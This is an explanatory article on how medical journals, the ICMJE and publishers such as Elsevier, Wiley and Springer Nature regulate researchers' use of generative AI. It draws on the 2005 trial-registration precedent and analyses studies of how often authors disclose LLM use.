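# Professional societies and journals as decentralized regulators of generative AI in medicine

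## How professional bodies set rules for generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text, having learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a product built on an LLM. Developers often replace a product's model without changing the product's name, so a claim about how well a chatbot answers medical questions means little without the model version, which is the particular release that a study tested or that the product runs on.

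Physicians and medical researchers use generative AI to draft papers, summarize records, write to patients and look up treatments. Government regulators cover some of these uses, such as certain software that advises clinicians, which falls under device law. But a physician who asks a general chatbot a question, or a researcher who has one rewrite a paragraph, mostly works without regulatory oversight. Professional bodies have written rules for many of the remaining uses.

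Medical journals are the most organized of these bodies. Many take their rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which describes itself as a small group of editors of general medical journals and representatives of a few related organizations. It meets once a year to revise its Recommendations on how to conduct, report and publish research. Fewer than twenty journals have an editor on the committee, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *The BMJ*, but many others follow the Recommendations. Since January 2026 the Recommendations have included a separate section on AI in publishing.

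Specialty societies are membership bodies of clinicians in one field that issue guidance, run courses and often publish journals. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, publishes *Annals of Internal Medicine*, whose editor sits on the ICMJE. Societies usually state their views on a new technology in position statements, which do not legally bind their members. Individual clinicians also take part by questioning a model or product, judging its answers and publishing the results, usually outside any regulatory process.

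Decentralized regulation means rule-making by many separate bodies that hold no state power. They cannot fine anyone or take a product off the market, so each relies on other means of influence.

Journals can enforce their rules on generative AI by refusing to consider manuscripts that break them. Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, and drug companies need them to persuade prescribers, so both have a strong reason to comply. This works only on people who want to publish, and only when they submit a manuscript.

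A professional society influences clinicians indirectly, partly through the standard of care, which is what a court expects of a reasonably careful clinician in the same situation. When a patient sues, expert witnesses can cite the society's guidance as evidence of that standard. The court need not follow the guidance, but a clinician who ignored it has more to explain to colleagues, hospital committees and judges.

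Clinicians who test products publish results that hospital buyers, other clinicians and developers may read, but they do not set rules. A vendor can lose a contract over a bad result, or the result can have no effect, since nobody has to act on it.

A rule needs four things to work. The requirement must be clear enough that people know how to comply and cannot plausibly claim to have complied when they have not. Someone must be able to check compliance. The rule-maker must actually impose a penalty for violations. And the people the rule governs must know about it. Strength in one of these does not make up for the lack of another. For example, an instruction to "use AI responsibly" could reach every physician in a country and still give an editor or a court nothing to check. Statutes need the same four things and can also lack them.

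### The registration rule of 2005

The best-documented case of journals changing conduct across medicine concerns clinical trials. In the early 2000s, a company could run five trials of a drug and publish only the two with good results, so the drug looked better to doctors who read the journals than it was. In *Clinical Trial Registration* (2004), a joint editorial by the ICMJE's members, DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues conceded that editors also preferred positive results.

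According to *History, Policies, and Laws*, an official timeline, Congress passed a law in 1997 requiring a public registry of trials, and the National Library of Medicine opened it in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov. Registration was voluntary except for trials that tested drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions under an investigational new drug application (IND), the filing through which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees tests of experimental drugs.

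Under the editors' 2004 statement, the 11 member journals would consider a trial only if its investigators had entered it in a public registry by the time the first patient enrolled. Trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005 had to meet this rule, while older trials had until September 13 of that year to register. The registry had to be free to the public, searchable, open to all registrants and managed by a non-profit organization, and it needed a way to validate the data. At the time, ClinicalTrials.gov was the only registry the editors knew of that met these requirements.

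De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) then tightened the trial registration requirement in *Update on Trials Registration*. Some companies had been entering "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, although US law already required the name. The group adopted a list of 20 data fields that a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting had drawn up, and warned that a blank or meaningless field would make a registration inadequate.

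*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the registry before the September deadline and four weeks after it.

| Records in ClinicalTrials.gov | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional trials from US federal bodies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Interventional trials from industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Interventional trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
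| Observational studies | 2,128 | 3,359 |
| All records | 13,153 | 22,714 |

The number of registered trials rose by 73 percent in under five months, with a sharp spike in the weeks around September 13. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the editors caused the rise, and other pressures were at work. Scandals over the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had embarrassed the industry, bills were before Congress, and drug makers' associations had promised more openness that January. Still, the kinds of trials added suggest that the journals were responsible. Commercial sponsors had 77 trials outside the IND system on the registry in May and 1,348 in October, although federal law did not require them to register any of these. The steepest rise was among universities, which depend on publication and had previously registered almost nothing.

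The quality of the entries improved less evenly. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 drug-trial records lacked a specific drug name; by October only 1 of 184 did. But companies left the primary outcome field blank in 24 percent of the industry trials registered between May and October. Pfizer completed it in 221 of 224 records and Novartis in 8 of 239. Among 657 completed entries from the ten largest companies, 31 percent gave both a specific measure and a time for taking it. The editors had complained in print that spring about missing drug names but not about vague outcomes, which may explain part of the difference.

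By April 2007 the registry held over 40,000 trials, and Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007), writing for the ICMJE in *Update on Trials Registration*, declared that registration had gone from the exception to the rule. That September the federal Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act extended the legal duty to register to more kinds of trial and to device studies. It also required sponsors to post results for certain trials or face fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal research grants. Zarin (2016) traced the Act's registration requirements to experience with both the 1997 law and the ICMJE policy. Weekly registrations then rose again, from about 250 to 360, according to *Clinical Trial Registration and Results Reporting* by Tse and Zarin (2009), who worked at the agency that runs the registry.

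The journals' rule worked because it made publication depend on an entry in a public registry. Anyone could check whether a trial had been registered on or before the date it enrolled its first participant. The journals that refused unregistered trials were the ones where researchers most wanted to publish. Word spread easily because all the member journals printed the same editorial at the same time and set one deadline. It also helped that the government had already built and paid for the registry, which the journals could hardly have supplied alone.

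### Where the gate leaks

The registration rule has held best in the journals whose editors wrote it, so the 2007 verdict was roughly right for a dozen journals but wrong for medical publishing as a whole. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* looked at randomized trials that leading clinical journals published in November 2010. In ICMJE member journals, 38 of 39 reports gave a registration number, compared with 95 of 190 in journals that only said they followed the ICMJE's requirements. In ten prominent specialty society journals, *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found that 10 percent of published trials had no registration and that nearly a quarter of the registered ones had registered late. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled more than 8,000 trials and found that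 half of those from recent years had no registration and four in five had not registered in advance.

*Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) traced 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Most had registered late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 had never registered. Journals eventually published 155 of them, all but one outside *The BMJ*, and 96 of those papers appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE. Only 24 papers openly acknowledged the defect. The sample consists of trials that *The BMJ*'s editors had flagged, so it cannot show how common late registration is, but it does show that a trial refused by one journal can often be published in another. Editors also have a reason not to enforce the rule, since a strict journal risks losing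 submissions to a lax one. Decentralized regulation has this weakness because no single body controls what every journal publishes.

Public records also did not make checking automatic. When *The BMJ*'s submission form asked authors whether they had registered their trials in advance, 60 of the 72 who answered for late-registered trials wrongly said that they had. Some may have been honestly confused, because US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls, while the ICMJE allows no delay. The ICMJE also has no means of checking whether journals follow its Recommendations. It used to list journals that said they did, but dropped the list after learning that many did not (ICMJE, 2025).

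Compliance with the statute is also incomplete, even though violators can be fined. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to be required to report results had posted none, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency rarely takes formal action. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013, and the FDA's public table, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, lists eight formal notices, with no fine recorded against any of them. This evidence suggests that making a rule legally enforceable adds little when the regulator seldom enforces it.

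### Research ethics: from self-discipline to statute

A generation earlier, American medicine had tried to regulate a harder matter, the treatment of people in experiments, and Congress ended up legislating. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, describe how Henry Beecher, a Harvard anesthesiologist, told journalists in 1965 that ethical breaches in research on patients were close to universal. *JAMA* rejected his paper, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in 1966 with 22 examples from respected investigators, whom Beecher left unnamed to protect them from prosecution. He thought the best protection was a conscientious and responsible investigator, and he wanted neither formal rules nor review committees.

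Beecher asked editors to refuse to publish improperly obtained data, however valuable. The ICMJE used the same sanction in 2005 to require trial registration, with much greater effect. Ingelfinger, an editor who had tried to follow Beecher's advice, reported in *The Unethical In Medical Ethics* (1975) that most biomedical editors now seemed willing to take on the responsibility but disagreed about how. Some preferred to print valid findings beside a critical editorial. A more basic problem was that few cases were flagrant. Ingelfinger asked how an editor should rate a gallstone trial in which patients on placebo would undergo two liver biopsies. Editors also couldn't learn from a manuscript what a doctor had told a patient at the bedside. They could refuse to publish, but they lacked a clear requirement and a record to check it against. An author's use of an LLM is closer to this case than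 to trial registration, since it happens out of the editor's sight and leaves no dated public entry.

In 1972 the Associated Press reported on the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had watched untreated syphilis run its course in some 400 Black men since 1932. Researchers withheld penicillin even after it became available. Federal regulations on human research followed on May 30, 1974, and the National Research Act in July. *Certificates of confidentiality* credits the 1972 reporting for these changes, while *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* also names the alarm that Beecher's article had raised among physicians. The press seems the more likely trigger, since the Act came two years after the Tuskegee story but eight years after Beecher's paper.

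Much of the profession's unease about the new regime was practical. Ingelfinger, who admitted he might be biased because a British exposé had listed one of his own experiments, compared the regime to Prussia's campaign against trichinosis, in which pork inspectors nearly outnumbered the people who raised and sold the pork. He doubted that anyone could legislate moral sensibility, and he expected investigators to leave for private practice, where they could experiment on patients with fewer constraints. But the local review committee, which he counted among the burdens, provided the local oversight that editors had lacked. It examined a study at the institution where the work took place, and it had to certify the institution's compliance to the government department funding the research.

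## What journals' written policies require

Because AI use leaves no public record, journals' rules on generative AI rely on authors to disclose which AI tools they used in a manuscript and for what. Authors have to work out what to declare from the wording of these rules.

### The ICMJE rules from 2023 to 2026

The ICMJE first addressed generative AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to *The ICMJE recommendations on AI*, a guide from the manuscript-editing company Editage, authors had to disclose AI use in the cover letter, acknowledgments or methods section, as appropriate, and could not list AI as an author. The committee also urged caution in using AI to evaluate manuscripts. In January 2024, it added guidance on acknowledging work done with AI and on using AI in peer review (ICMJE, 2024).

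The January 2026 revision gathered these rules into a new Section V, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. Section V repeats some older text because some readers look up only the section they need (ICMJE, 2026). The committee also revised its guidance on scientific misconduct.

Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI, and authors who did should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the manuscript. Authors are responsible for any plagiarism in AI-generated material and may not cite that material as a primary source. If authors don't disclose AI use, journals may have to take corrective action and may treat the omission as misconduct "in some circumstances". The passage doesn't list those circumstances but refers to the general sections on corrections and misconduct.

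ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy on AI or ask permission before using it, and to disclose any use. In *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, ICMJE tells editors to ask authors about AI use, watch for authors who conceal it, and disclose any AI that the journal uses for copy-editing.

The limits on uploading manuscripts are less consistent. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* bars editors, reviewers and publishers from putting a manuscript into an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. But its section for reviewers allows such uploads where the journal permits them. Reviewers therefore have conflicting guidance when the journal permits uploads but the authors have not agreed to them.

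Publishers differ on whether reviewers may put manuscripts into generative AI tools. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, bars reviewers from uploading any part of a manuscript, even to a tool that its vendor describes as private. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* leaves room for limited use of manuscript content in secure or institutionally approved tools.

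Both rules are hard to enforce. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at *JAMA*, said at a panel of journal editors in August 2026 that the journal records suspected AI use by reviewers. Hswen said violations are difficult to prove, and difficult to act on when qualified reviewers are scarce (Yan, Glickman and colleagues 2026, *Generative AI in Publishing*).

### Why AI cannot be an author

The ICMJE and the main publishers all bar AI from authorship on the ground that an author must be accountable. Elsevier's policy, for example, requires an author to be able to approve the final version, agree to its submission, and ensure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity. Nobody can discipline an LLM or call it before a misconduct inquiry, so the argument would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

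Human authors can meet this test even when they can't check every part of their paper, because their duty is to get questions about it investigated. A cardiologist who can't check the paper's genetic analysis, for example, can go back to the geneticist.

An audience member at the editors' panel asked how to assign credit when a powerful system produces correct and creative research but cannot be a coauthor. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, distinguished intellectual contribution from the ability to accept responsibility. Wang and another panelist, Minge Xie, accepted that AI may come to supply a major share of the intellectual work, but the panel took the question no further. The accountability argument concerns only responsibility, so it can't settle who deserves credit. If a model devised an analysis and a person merely checked it, the ban on AI authorship would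 leave that person as sole author, with credit for ideas that weren't theirs. Under the current rules only disclosure can correct this, so researchers should disclose what the tool contributed as well as its name.

The ban makes a person accountable for errors without ensuring that this person understood the work or checked it for mistakes. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, described postdoctoral researchers who brought back plausible material from AI but could not explain it when questioned. They could still have signed a paper and accepted full responsibility for it.

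### Where the publishers part ways

The *Science* journals began with the strictest rule. In January 2023 their editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp, wrote that authors could not use text or images from AI tools, and that doing so would be misconduct on a par with plagiarism. By November the journals had lifted the ban, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, provided that authors noted AI use in the cover letter and acknowledgments and gave the full prompt. The current rules require authors to declare AI use for some tasks but not others, according to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks.

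Springer Nature's current guidance says authors should declare "AI assisted copy editing." The publisher previously exempted it from disclosure, both in its 2025 policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and, as late as March 2026, in *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a framework issued in August, sorts uses of AI by risk rather than by tool. Polishing language is green, which means it is permitted. Comparing results with the literature is amber, which means authors must verify the output and disclose the use. Fabricating data is red, as is using an LLM to generate a study's core reasoning without disclosing it.

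Wiley requires a description of any substantial editing, drafting or translation done with AI, but not of general editing for clarity, according to *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary by Enago, another editing company. Wiley's October 2025 rules prohibit AI-edited photographs but allow some conceptual illustrations made with AI, according to infoDOCKET's *New Wiley Guidelines Give Researchers Clear Path Forward in Responsible AI Use* (2025).

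The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's family of journals, tightened its rules in August 2026. Authors may no longer use AI to draft opinion articles, letters or replies to reviewers. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from an information standards body, mentions a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses and a rationale for the prohibitions. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary on a rheumatology news site, reports that editors had seen a surge of opinion pieces and letters from authors with no expertise in the topic, as well as citations to papers that don't exist. RheumNow describes a ban on AI-generated references, while Yan and colleagues report that the journals discourage them.

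| Publisher or family | Uses to disclose | Exempt uses | Where authors disclose | AI images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Help with the manuscript beyond basic checks | Grammar, spelling and punctuation checks; assistive tools for disability | Separate declaration before the references; Methods for research use | Diagrams yes; charts only if derived reproducibly from the data; no scans, microscopy or patient images |
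| Wiley | Substantial editing, drafting or translation | Spelling, grammar and general editing | Methods, disclosure statement or acknowledgments | Some conceptual illustrations; no AI-edited photographs |
| Springer Nature | Generative AI use, including copy editing | None for copy editing | AI Use Declaration at the end; Methods for research use | Generally no; flow charts and simple graphs fall outside the policy |
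| *Science* journals | Drafting, translation, editing of data graphics | Language refinement, literature searches, help gathering references | Acknowledgments or Methods, with a note in the cover letter | Only with the editors' permission |
| JAMA Network | Drafting, literature searches, translation | Grammar and spelling checks | Acknowledgments; Methods or figure legend for research and graphics | No clinical images outside disclosed research methods; charts of results yes |

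The publishers agree most closely on images that serve as evidence, but they differ on conceptual diagrams. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) explains that Elsevier distinguishes these diagrams from images that represent research evidence. A researcher who uses an AI tool to draw how a drug blocks a receptor could publish the drawing in an Elsevier journal by disclosing the tool in the caption and the declaration. A *Science* journal would require an editor's permission, and Springer Nature includes scientific diagrams in its general ban.

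### One manuscript under each policy

Suppose a team of physicians writes up a trial of a blood pressure drug. They paste the draft into a chatbot to smooth the English and have it write one paragraph of the discussion comparing their result with earlier trials. They check and revise that paragraph before submitting.

Under the ICMJE's rules, the team should disclose both uses in the cover letter and the manuscript, naming the tool and the purpose. The committee describes AI grammar correction as "generally viewed as acceptable", but that doesn't exempt authors from disclosing it.

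The AI-drafted paragraph needs disclosure everywhere, though each publisher wants something different:

- **Elsevier** provides a template. The team fills in the tool and the reason for using it, and states that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility.
- **Wiley** requires them to describe the drafting in the Methods section, a disclosure statement or the acknowledgments.
- **Springer Nature** would put a comparison with the literature in its amber class, so the team must verify the paragraph and report the tool in an AI Use Declaration.
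- **The *Science* journals** want the model's name and version in the acknowledgments, and a note in the cover letter.
- **The JAMA Network** wants the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, an account of how and where the team applied it, and an acceptance of responsibility. If the team were submitting a letter instead of a trial report, they could not use the paragraph at all.

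The *Science* journals do not require authors to disclose using AI to gather citations, while the JAMA Network discourages the practice. Elsevier warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection.

Journals disagree more about using AI to smooth the English. The *Science* guidelines require no declaration for it, Wiley requires one only if the editing was substantial, and Springer Nature requires one. Elsevier exempts grammar checks but not substantive changes to sentence structure, and a chatbot told to smooth a whole draft will probably make some. The JAMA Network exempts grammar and spelling. Its earlier instructions, reproduced in HMSOM Library's *Using AI in Preparing Your Manuscript*, covered AI used to "create, review, revise, or edit" content, except for basic checking tools. AMA Style Insider's *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?*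 gives a model acknowledgment for ChatGPT editing a text for fluency. A cautious team would therefore declare smoothing to JAMA Network journals too.

So if *Science* rejected the trial report and the team sent it to a Springer Nature journal, they would have to declare editing that *Science* had not required them to declare. Authors must also decide for themselves when editing becomes substantial. The European Association of Science Editors notes in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* that it may be hard to distinguish an author who edits AI text from one who has AI edit their own. The STM Association, the trade body for academic publishers, proposed common categories of AI use, including one for refining language and another for drafting, in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). But it left each publisher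 to decide what authors must declare in each category.

An editor who doubted a team's statement about AI use would need records to check it. Elsevier advises authors to keep prompts, outputs and drafts with tracked changes, and to provide documentation if an editor asks. *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025) tells authors to document how they verified AI content, and Wiley may request a missing disclosure even after publication.

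Such records can be hard to keep. An audience member at the editors' panel had consulted many models in about a hundred exchanges and could no longer reconstruct them all. Albert advised honestly describing the general pattern of use, while Hswen considered the model version, prompts and dates essential. The panel's article discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped organize and draft it in August 2026 but omits the model version, so the disclosure would be incomplete under the JAMA Network's list.

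Penalties are mostly discretionary. *Science* editors "may decline" a manuscript over inappropriate AI use, and its current guidelines no longer include the 2023 threat of a misconduct finding. Wiley's guidelines, according to infoDOCKET, state that AI use should not lead to automatic rejection. EASE recommends that journals publish the consequences of a violation, offer a way to appeal, and report regularly on adherence.

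### What audits of the policies found

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2025) audited these policies in *Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing*, reading the instructions of 340 medical journals during one week in July 2024 and counting the rules in them. They took the 200 top-ranked journals by citations and a random sample of 140 from the rest. About 95 percent of the top journals and 87 percent of the others had guidelines for authors or referred them to those of the ICMJE, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) or the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME).

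Of these journals, 232 had rules of their own or from their publisher, and none of the 232 banned generative AI outright. The study then recorded which topics the rules covered.

| Topic covered in the journal's own rules | Top-ranked journals (160) | Other journals (72) |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting AI use | 97% | 99% |
| AI as an author | 92% | 96% |
| Image generation | 56% | 49% |
| Checking AI output for errors | 54% | 54% |
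| Language editing | 50% | 61% |
| Data analysis and interpretation | 33% | 17% |

All journals that covered language editing allowed AI for it, and all that covered authorship barred AI from being an author. They differed on whether to allow AI for manuscript writing, data analysis and images. Of the 98 top journals with their own rules for reviewers, 50 forbade AI and 48 allowed it. None of the three outside guidelines covered language editing at the time, which may help explain why so many journals didn't mention it and why the others set different disclosure rules. The ICMJE's 2026 sentence on grammar only partly fills that gap.

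A later audit, *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026), examined the 100 top-ranked neurology journals and found that 97 had AI policies as of July 31, 2025. All 97 barred listing AI as an author, and 96 required disclosure. Most allowed AI-assisted writing (93) and AI-generated content (77). Thirty-seven journals allowed AI images, 39 prohibited them and 24 gave no rule. The three journals without a policy did not reply to weekly emails sent over three weeks.

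Only 14 of the neurology journals cited the ICMJE, although Yin and colleagues had found that medical journals cited it more than any other outside guideline. The two teams sampled different journals and may have counted references differently, so the gap is not evidence that journals now cite the ICMJE less. MedBound Times' *No AI Authors, No Fake Citations* reported in 2026 that researchers who compared the rules of 15 major publishers found broad agreement on principles but not on practice.

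Springer Nature, Wiley and Elsevier published 47 of the 100 neurology journals, so that audit probably counted a few corporate policies many times over. A yes-or-no code also hides differences that matter to authors, because a publisher that exempts copy editing and one that doesn't both count as requiring disclosure. The figures are dated too, as both audits predate the ICMJE's Section V and Springer Nature has since reversed its rule on copy editing.

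An audit of journals' instructions also can't show whether authors read and follow them, or whether any editor has acted on a breach. Enforcement can't be assumed, since many journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE did not consistently apply its trial registration rule.

### Who writes a journal's policy

Comments from the editors' panel help explain why policies vary, though the panelists did not speak officially for their journals, and most edited statistical rather than medical ones. Albert's *Statistics in Medicine* followed the policy of its publisher, Wiley. *The American Statistician* followed requirements of the American Statistical Association, a professional society. The *Journal of Data Science* had its own policy, but Jun Yan, who co-edits it, and a fellow editor disagreed about whether authors should use AI to generate ideas. The *Annals of Statistics* had no AI policy and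 relied on its general rules about authorship and confidentiality.

An editor who adopts a publisher's policy may never have decided where copy editing ends and drafting begins. This reliance on publishers also limits the ICMJE, because its revisions reach authors only if whoever writes a journal's policy adopts them. The team with the blood pressure trial could follow Wiley's rules exactly without disclosing the chatbot's general editing, and still fall short of the ICMJE's requirements.

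## How often authors disclose AI use, and why most do not

Disclosure rates range from 0.1 percent of papers across journals in all the sciences to nearly two-thirds at one computer science conference. Medical journals are near the bottom, at about 3 to 6 percent of submissions. The rates differ partly because researchers counted disclosures differently, partly because venues ask about AI use in different ways, and partly because some authors used AI without disclosing it.

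### Five million papers and 76 disclosures

The largest count is He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. The two Peking University researchers studied 5,114 journals ranked in the top quarter of their fields by citations. In January 2025 they collected each journal's policy on authors' use of AI in writing and classified the policies with two LLMs, settling disagreements by hand. They found that 3,556 journals required disclosure, 1,529 had no rule, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. One of those two, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, said it did so because its office could not screen for AI tools consistently.

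He and Bu then estimated how much LLM text appeared in the abstracts of 5,235,012 papers from January 2021 to June 2025. The estimate rose from 2023 onward, fastest in the physical sciences, in open-access journals and among authors outside English-speaking countries. It followed nearly the same curve in journals with and without AI policies. On a logarithmic scale, monthly growth averaged 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.72). Other measures, such as counts of words that LLMs overuse, showed the same rise.

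Almost none of the policies is meant to reduce AI writing, although the paper's title treats the growth in AI text as a policy failure. Among the journals that allow AI, 96.8 percent permit it for writing and editing. If every author in those journals had used an LLM and disclosed it, the policies would have worked perfectly, and AI text would have grown no less. He and Bu partly concede this, writing that the true objective may be to regulate AI use and prevent misconduct. Growth in AI text would be a fair test only for the 27 journals that ban AI, and those are too few to analyze.

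Another problem is that He and Bu did not know when each policy had begun. They recorded the policies as they stood in January 2025 and again that October, so a journal that adopted its rule in December 2024 counts as having a policy when it published papers in 2023. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of them from the group without a rule in January, so up to half of the comparison group was adopting policies around the end of the study period. Zarin and colleagues could compare the trial registry before and after a known deadline in 2005, but He and Bu had no such deadline. They acknowledge that some policies may have been too recent to show an effect.

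The test could also have missed a real difference. The reported test statistics imply that it compared only about 29 monthly growth figures in each group. If growth was measured in natural logarithms, the two averages would compound over 29 months to roughly 3.4-fold growth with a policy and 5.5-fold without. Noise in the first or last month could produce a gap of that size, so the gap is not evidence that policies slowed growth, but it does make "no significant difference" a weak finding.

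He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers for passages that mentioned AI tools, then used an LLM to judge whether each passage disclosed help with writing. Of the 75,172 papers published from 2023 onward, 76 disclosed such help, or about 0.1 percent. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025, which He and Bu read as a sign that policies may be moving some researchers toward openness. But about two thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with AI policies, no more than the 70 percent of all the journals that had one. If the policies were producing the disclosures, that share should be higher, though with only 76 papers it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

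Other factors also keep the count low. It covers only the printed text, so it misses disclosures in cover letters and submission forms, and He and Bu do not report how many printed statements their search missed. The papers searched also include some whose authors never used an LLM and some in journals that did not ask for disclosure.

### What the ratio of 40 to 1 measures

He and Bu divided their estimate of AI text by the disclosure rate and got about 40 to 1 for the first quarter of 2025, which they interpreted as one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported the same interpretation. It is correct only if the estimate is a share of papers, not a share of text.

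The method comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. It does not judge any single paper. It starts from two collections, one of human text from before ChatGPT and one of similar passages that an LLM wrote, and measures how often each word turns up in each. New writing is then treated as a mixture of the two:

share of sentences with a given word = (1 − α) × human rate + α × LLM rate

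As an invented example, suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 5 percent of LLM sentences. If it appears in 1.8 percent of the sentences in a new batch, then α, the share of LLM sentences, is 0.2, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The method does this for many words at once and picks the α that makes the overall pattern of word use most likely. When Liang and colleagues tested it on human and LLM text mixed in known proportions, their estimates fell within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

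The method can use either sentences or whole documents as its unit. Liang and colleagues used sentences for their main results, so their α is the share of sentences that an LLM substantially altered. He and Bu applied the method to the adjectives in each group of abstracts. They define their figure as an estimated probability that AI content is present across the group, but do not state their unit. If they followed the method they cite, they divided a share of text by a share of papers, so the result is not a ratio of users to disclosers.

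A ratio of 40 and a disclosure rate of 0.43 percent imply that α was about 17 percent. If α is the share of sentences that an LLM rewrote, the ratio of 40 holds only if users had it rewrite their whole abstracts, in which case 17 percent of papers used one. If they typically had it rewrite half the sentences, 34 percent of papers used one, the true ratio is about 80, and the press version understates how many users did not disclose.

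The 40-to-1 ratio is uncertain for other reasons too. Liang and colleagues measured an α of 2.4 to 3.4 percent in November 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and subtracting 3 points from 17 lowers the ratio to about 33. He and Bu's full-text sample has only 4,513 papers from 2025, so a rate of 0.43 percent means at most 19 papers disclosed AI use. With so few papers, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 25 and 70. The sample also overrepresents journals that publish mostly open access, which supplied two thirds of the full texts but only about a quarter of all the papers, and AI text grew faster in open-access journals. It is safe to conclude that authors who used AI without disclosing it far outnumbered those who disclosed it, but not that the ratio was 40 to 1.

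In Liang and colleagues' tests, using an LLM only for light proofreading raised α, the estimated share of LLM-modified text, by about one percentage point. Much of what the method detects is therefore heavier rewriting, which most publishers want authors to disclose even when they exempt grammar checks. However, He and Bu caution that they could not distinguish permitted polishing from text that an LLM wrote from scratch.

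### What medical authors declare at submission

The JAMA Network and the BMJ Group ask authors at submission whether they used AI, and both have published the results. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, examined 82,829 manuscripts that 13 JAMA Network journals received between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2,257 of them, or 2.7 percent, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6 to 4.2 percent. The team later extended the count in a letter to *JAMA*. According to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog's repost of a MedPage Today report, the letter covered more than 105,000 manuscripts up to October 2025 and put the rate at 3.3 percent overall and almost 6 percent by the end of that period.

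BMJ Group made its question about AI use mandatory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found that authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 (5.7 percent) of the 25,114 research manuscripts that 49 journals received over the next seven months. Among those who disclosed AI use, 87 percent had used it to improve their writing and 1 percent to write code. Nearly a third did not name the tool, according to Awesome Capital.

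The BMJ team compared its 5.7 percent disclosure rate with surveys in which 28 to 76 percent of researchers reported using AI, and concluded that authors probably underreport. They may well be right, but the surveys cover any use of AI in research, while the disclosure form covers a single manuscript. A researcher who uses a chatbot for one paper in five would count as a user in the surveys but correctly answer no on the form for the other four.

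In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues ran a commercial AI-text detector over 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025, and read the acknowledgments for disclosures of LLM help with the writing. The detector flagged 195 articles. Authors had disclosed such help in 15 articles, only six of which were flagged, so about one flagged article in 32 carried a disclosure. Some of the flags were mistakes, since the detector had flagged up to 2.2 percent of a month's articles before ChatGPT's release. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of articles throughout, about 73 of the 195 flags were errors, and there was still only about one disclosure for every 20 correctly flagged articles.

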